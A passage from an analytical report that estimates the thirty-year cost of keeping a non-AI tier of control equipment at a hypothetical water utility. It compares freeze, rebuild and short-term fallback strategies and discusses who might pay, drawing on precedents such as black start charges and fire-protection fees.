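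| Copper telephone lines | Decades | Power and signals | Telephone companies | Shrinking | Constant | No | Owners' support |

No owner kept its system entirely unchanged. New York's relays and Minuteman III have lasted partly because their owners can change the design and have enough copies to make repair work worthwhile. But control of the design helps only if the owner wants to keep the system running, and the Coast Guard closed LORAN-C even though it controlled the system.

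Parts were the main early problem in only four of the eleven cases in the table, and in all four the owners were also losing, or expected to lose, the people who understood the equipment. Stockpiling spare parts would therefore have solved less than half of the problems.

Nearly all of these systems were also in use every day, so staff noticed faults quickly and stayed in practice. A non-AI tier would be idle most of the time, so the table makes it look easier to sustain than it would be. A utility could reduce this problem by using the tier for real work at each site in turn. If it had 20 pumping stations and ran a different one without AI each week, staff at each station would get two or three weeks of practice a year.

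### The systems that nobody remembers

Reporters don't visit control systems that their owners scrapped after twelve years, so the reported cases overrepresent systems that lasted. Suppose 100 owners each freeze a system, and 5% of the remaining owners abandon the freeze each year. Half give up within 14 years, but about eight are still going after 50. Someone who studied only those eight would wrongly conclude that frozen systems typically last at least 50 years.

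The cases overrepresent both systems that ran into trouble and systems that lasted a long time. Fogbank and the Newark outages became famous because they went wrong, while few people write about a relay that has started the same pump without incident since 1975. The table therefore can't show what share of old systems survive. The FAA's review comes closer because it covered all 138 of the agency's systems at the time. It rated about three-quarters of them unsustainable or potentially unsustainable, but it left out systems the FAA had already retired.

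The Pentagon's cost figures have a similar gap. The Defense Standardization Program Office reports that analysts deleted cases where organizations had reported no solution. If some of those cases involved parts that were impossible to replace at a reasonable price, the published averages are too low.

### Six ways for a tier to fail

An owner can estimate when a tier would run out of parts by dividing the remaining spares by the number used each year. The owner can then compare that time with how long a replacement would take.

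Konoza's simulation suggests that a few parts deserve most of the attention. One type of part, on one type of card, caused the first unfixable failure in 82% of the simulated futures. The decline after a first failure could be gradual, as with another type of card that took 6.3 years on average to go from its first unfixable failure to the loss of every copy.

An owner can lose the knowledge needed for repairs while it still has the spare parts. Water utilities already collect some of the warning signs. The benchmarking survey described by the American Water Works Association (AWWA, 2020) covers staff turnover, vacancies, the share of employees eligible to retire, and hours of emergency training per employee. A more direct sign is that the newest technician can't complete a repair from the manual. *Obsolescence Management for Long-life Contracts* (Romero Rojo, Roy and Shehab, 2009) describes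 lost skills as the only kind of obsolescence that an owner can completely prevent, with a register of skills, training and standard tools. That is too optimistic, because no register could have listed the Fogbank impurity, which nobody knew about.

Software becomes unsafe when known flaws accumulate faster than the owner can fix or block them. The vendor's end-of-support date is the obvious warning, but it comes too late if testing and installing a replacement takes three years. The owner should also track how many published flaws in the tier's software remain open and how old the oldest is.

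A shared service usually loses customers before it closes, as LORAN-C did. Other warning signs are that the provider refuses new orders, raises prices steeply or keeps announcing reviews.

Funding is most at risk when nothing has gone wrong for a long time. Geer argues that as the intervals between accidents lengthen, people assume they are safe and depend even more on the system that could fail. They will also find it harder to see why they are paying for a backup. Useful early signs are a growing list of postponed repairs and canceled drills, since canceling a drill saves money immediately and nothing visibly breaks.

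None of the eleven cases shows how AI might enter a non-AI tier unnoticed, because none of the owners was trying to keep AI out. An inspector could compare the hardware and software versions in each station with an approved list. A version that isn't on the list, or a device that suddenly needs an internet connection, would be a reason to investigate. The owner would also have to ask contractors which tools they used, since inspecting the station wouldn't reveal that.

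### A thirty-year estimate

A hypothetical regional water utility serves 500,000 people and has a non-AI tier of 400 control units. Each unit has a controller, sensors, a radio and batteries, and together the units contain 2,000 distinct parts. The parts could range widely in age. PJM, the company that coordinates the power grid across 13 eastern and midwestern states, has a comparable list for grid equipment. Its *Spare Equipment Philosophy for Bulk Electric System Facilities & Interfaces* covers electromechanical, solid-state and microprocessor relays, as well as controllers, batteries and chargers.

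If each part stays on sale for 30 years and the utility's parts are of all ages, about one in 30, or 3%, will go out of production each year. *How Component Obsolescence Feeds the Counterfeit Supply Chain* (Fleischer, 2026) reports that the expected market life of a chip fell from 30 years in 1970 to 10 years by 2014, which implies a rate of 10%. Makers of the most advanced chips now often announce the end of production within two to five years. A tier of relays and simple chips might stay near 3%, or 60 parts a year.

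At the Pentagon's average of $159,000 a case, 60 cases would cost about $9.5 million a year in 2014 dollars, excluding the parts the utility buys. That average includes replacements of whole systems, so budgeting separately for a rebuild would count some of that work twice. Without those replacements, the average is about $60,500 a case and the yearly cost is $3.6 million. If the utility needed only the six cheaper kinds of fix, the yearly cost would be $0.6 million.

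These averages come from military equipment, mostly in aircraft, but fixes for the survey's ground equipment were no easier. About 10% of the ground equipment cases required a new source, a redesign or a system replacement, compared with 7% of all cases. A water utility may still pay less per fix because its parts don't have to pass military tests. No newer averages are available. The Pentagon reissued its guidebook in January 2026, but Defense Acquisition Magazine (2026) describes only two limited changes, to management plans and foreign military sales.

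The table below is in 2026 dollars. The survey's costs are a third higher than in 2014, based on Mandelbaum and Patterson's figures for 2022 and assumed inflation of 16% since then.

| Item | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct parts | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Share going out of production each year | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| Engineering cost per case | $12,000 | $80,000 | $210,000 |
| **Obsolete parts, total** | $7.2 million | $144 million | $945 million |
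| **Spares and storage** | $3.6 million | $7 million | $19.4 million |
| **Staff** | $18 million | $36 million | $72 million |
| **Training** | $1.2 million | $4.8 million | $19.2 million |
| **Drills** | $1.6 million | $3.2 million | $15.1 million |
| **One rebuild** | $7.5 million | $20 million | $60 million |
| **Total over 30 years** | $39 million | $215 million | $1.13 billion |
| **Per person per year** | $2.60 | $14.30 | $75 |

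The lines below obsolete parts rest on assumptions, not on a real utility's accounts:

- **Spares.** A spare control unit costs $15,000, and 1%, 2% or 4% of the units fail each year. To be 95% sure of having enough, the utility buys 138, 266 or 516 spares. Storage costs 5% of the stock's value each year, or 10% in the high case, and the stock averages half its original size.
- **Staff.** The tier needs 4, 8 or 16 people beyond the utility's normal staff, at $150,000 each a year including benefits and overheads.
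- **Training.** Each person stays for 15 years after one, two or four years of paid training.
- **Drills.** A drill fills 20 posts around the clock at $75 an hour. It lasts three days every other year in the low case, three days a year in the central case and two weeks a year in the high case.
- **Rebuild.** The utility pays $6 million for 400 new units. Design adds $1.5 million in the low case, about the survey's average for redesigning one assembly, and $14 million in the central case, about its average for replacing a system. The high case triples the central total, to allow for the kind of overrun seen in the missile and air traffic programs.

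A real utility could replace the staffing assumption with figures from its peers. AWWA's *Utility benchmarking provides useful staffing level comparisons* (2025) describes a survey in which utilities report their staffing in 20 categories and compare it with that of other utilities.

The total depends most on the engineering cost per case. Changing only that figure moves the total from the central $215 million down to $93 million or up to $449 million. Halving the staff and their training lowers it only to $195 million, and doubling them raises it only to $256 million. The choice of chips also matters. If parts went out of production at 10% a year, as Fleischer's figure for 2014 implies, the total would be $551 million.

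In the central case, the rebuild is less than a tenth of the total cost. As with LORAN-C, the figures don't support Geer's view of the costs, although lower engineering costs would narrow the gap between what upkeep and rebuilding cost.

### Four strategies compared

The central case is roughly a functional freeze, since it allows substitutes and assumes they will go out of production too. The same utility could instead choose a strict freeze, rebuild on simpler hardware, or prepare only for a short outage. With the same wages and prices, the strategies compare as follows.

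| Strategy | One utility alone | Each of ten utilities with one design | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict freeze with a stockpile | $90 million | $61 million | Wrong forecasts, unpatched software |
| Functional freeze | $215 million | $73 million | New parts that behave differently or contain AI |
| Planned rebuilding on simple hardware | $102 million | $67 million | Cost overruns, fewer functions |
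| Fallback for weeks or months | $20 million | $20 million | An outage that lasts longer |

Under the strict freeze, the utility makes a life-of-need buy for all 2,000 parts at the start. Arranging the purchases costs $14 million. Spares are allotted another $14 million, double the central allowance, because the utility needs loose components as well as whole units. If the utility buys enough to be 95% sure of each part, about 100 of the 2,000 will still run out. At the survey's average cost of a new source, these shortages would cost $87 million. Buying enough to be 99% sure of each part cuts the shortages to 20 and their cost to about $17 million, the figure in the table.

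That result depends heavily on the forecasts of failure rates. If those forecasts were too low and 200 parts ran out, the strict freeze would cost about $247 million, more than the functional freeze. Owning the drawings would reduce that cost by about $32 million for every 20 parts, at Mandelbaum and Patterson's averages. The strict freeze would also leave the utility with thirty-year-old equipment, so a permanent tier would need a rebuild soon afterward.

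Salvaging parts from discarded cards can also make a stockpile last longer, but the salvaged parts cost money to store. In Konoza's simulation, running until the first unfixable failure cost $9.6 million without salvage and $15.2 million with it. If parts with no failure history all began failing immediately, salvage would avoid 17 redesigns by 2050 and save $25.5 million, minus the cost of the extra storage.

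Planned rebuilding on simple hardware means replacing complicated controls with relays, pressure switches and short programs, then doing it again after fifteen years. The survey gives some support for this approach. Among cases involving electronic parts, 9% needed one of the three expensive fixes, compared with less than 3% for electrical and mechanical parts, which include relays. Assuming each kind of fix costs the same whatever the part, and again excluding system replacements, the average cost per case is about $85,000 for electronic parts and $18,000 for electrical and mechanical parts.

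The table assumes that simpler controls have 500 distinct parts at the lower cost, which comes to $11 million over 30 years, and that the two rebuilds cost $20 million each. For a utility on its own, rebuilding therefore costs less than half as much as a functional freeze. If both rebuilds cost three times as much as planned, the total would be $182 million, still less than the functional freeze. But simple controls can't do everything that complicated ones can, so this strategy suits pumps better than a regional power grid.

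A fallback for weeks or months is cheap because the utility doesn't have to preserve anything for decades. The estimate includes $6 million of local controls, two extra employees and their training, and a three-day drill every year. Over three months, the utility would expect two of its 400 units to fail, and stocking five spares would give it a 98% chance of having enough spares. It would replace its ordinary equipment as usual. This strategy meets the demands in CI Fortify, but it offers little protection if every replacement on the market contains AI.

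Sharing a design changes the comparison more than choosing a different freeze. When ten utilities split the engineering, each of the three long-term strategies costs between $61 million and $73 million per utility, and staff become the largest expense. The estimate is too rough to distinguish between totals this close, so the utilities could choose mainly on risk. Sharing also means that one flaw could affect all ten.

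### Who would pay

Electricity customers already pay for equipment that almost never runs. Most power stations need electricity from the grid to restart after a total blackout. Grid operators therefore pay some stations to provide a service called black start, keeping equipment such as diesel generators so that they can restart without grid power.

Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) puts the cost of black start on PJM's grid at $51 million in 2025, down from $74 million in 2024. The 2025 cost was six cents per megawatt-hour, or about 0.1% of the wholesale bill. PJM serves 67 million people, according to E&E News' *Electricity costs in PJM climbed 56% in 2025* (2026), so the cost averages about 76 cents per person a year. The short fallback would cost the invented utility's customers about $1.30 each a year, and planned rebuilding about $6.80.

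The method of payment is also worth copying. PJM used to base part of the payment on an estimate of what a new power station would need to earn from the market for generating capacity. A filing by PJM (2025) shows that this estimate was fairly stable for 12 years but then became less so. From September 2025, PJM replaced it with a fixed rate that rises with an index of construction costs (*Black Start Annual Revenue Fixed Rate*, 2026). A non-AI tier needs the same protection, because its costs continue whatever its market value that year.

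But black start stations can sell electricity for the rest of the year, while a non-AI tier may earn nothing. Fire hydrants are a closer precedent for a water utility. Utilities build larger mains, pumps and tanks than daily use requires so that firefighters have enough water, and many American utilities recover the extra cost through a separate fire-protection charge. They could charge for a non-AI tier in the same way if their regulators agreed.

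A government that benefited from the tier could pay for part of it, perhaps through an availability contract, which Romero Rojo and colleagues describe as increasingly common in defense. Under such a contract, the customer pays the supplier to keep a system usable for a set share of the time, such as 99.5%, and not just for parts and repairs. For a non-AI tier, payment could depend on passing unannounced drills. But the supplier has to estimate obsolescence costs before signing, and few companies would accept a fixed price for thirty years when the plausible total ranges from $39 million to $1.13 billion.

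Voluntary pools are another possibility, and nuclear plants already use them for spares. Geer warns that people share a risk willingly only while none of them can predict who will suffer. Detailed data could let them predict it. A mountain town whose water flows downhill without pumps would know it needed the pool less than its neighbors, and might leave. Each departure would raise the cost for the rest. A compulsory charge across a whole region, like the one for black start, would stop towns from leaving, but the mountain town would have good reason to ask for a discount.
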